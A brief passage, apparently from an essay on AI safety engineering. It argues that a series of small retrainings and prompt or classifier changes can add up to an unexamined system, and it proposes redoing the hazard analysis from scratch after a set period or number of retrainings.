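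On this reading, each safety retraining redesigns the implementation but keeps most of the goals, and the prompt and classifier changes between retrainings are smaller modifications. The remaining danger is that twenty small modifications, each with an acceptable impact analysis, can add up to a system that nobody has examined as a whole. A developer could apply Anthropic's former six-month rule to its hazard analysis, redoing the analysis from the beginning after a set period or number of retrainings, even if no single retraining seemed important.
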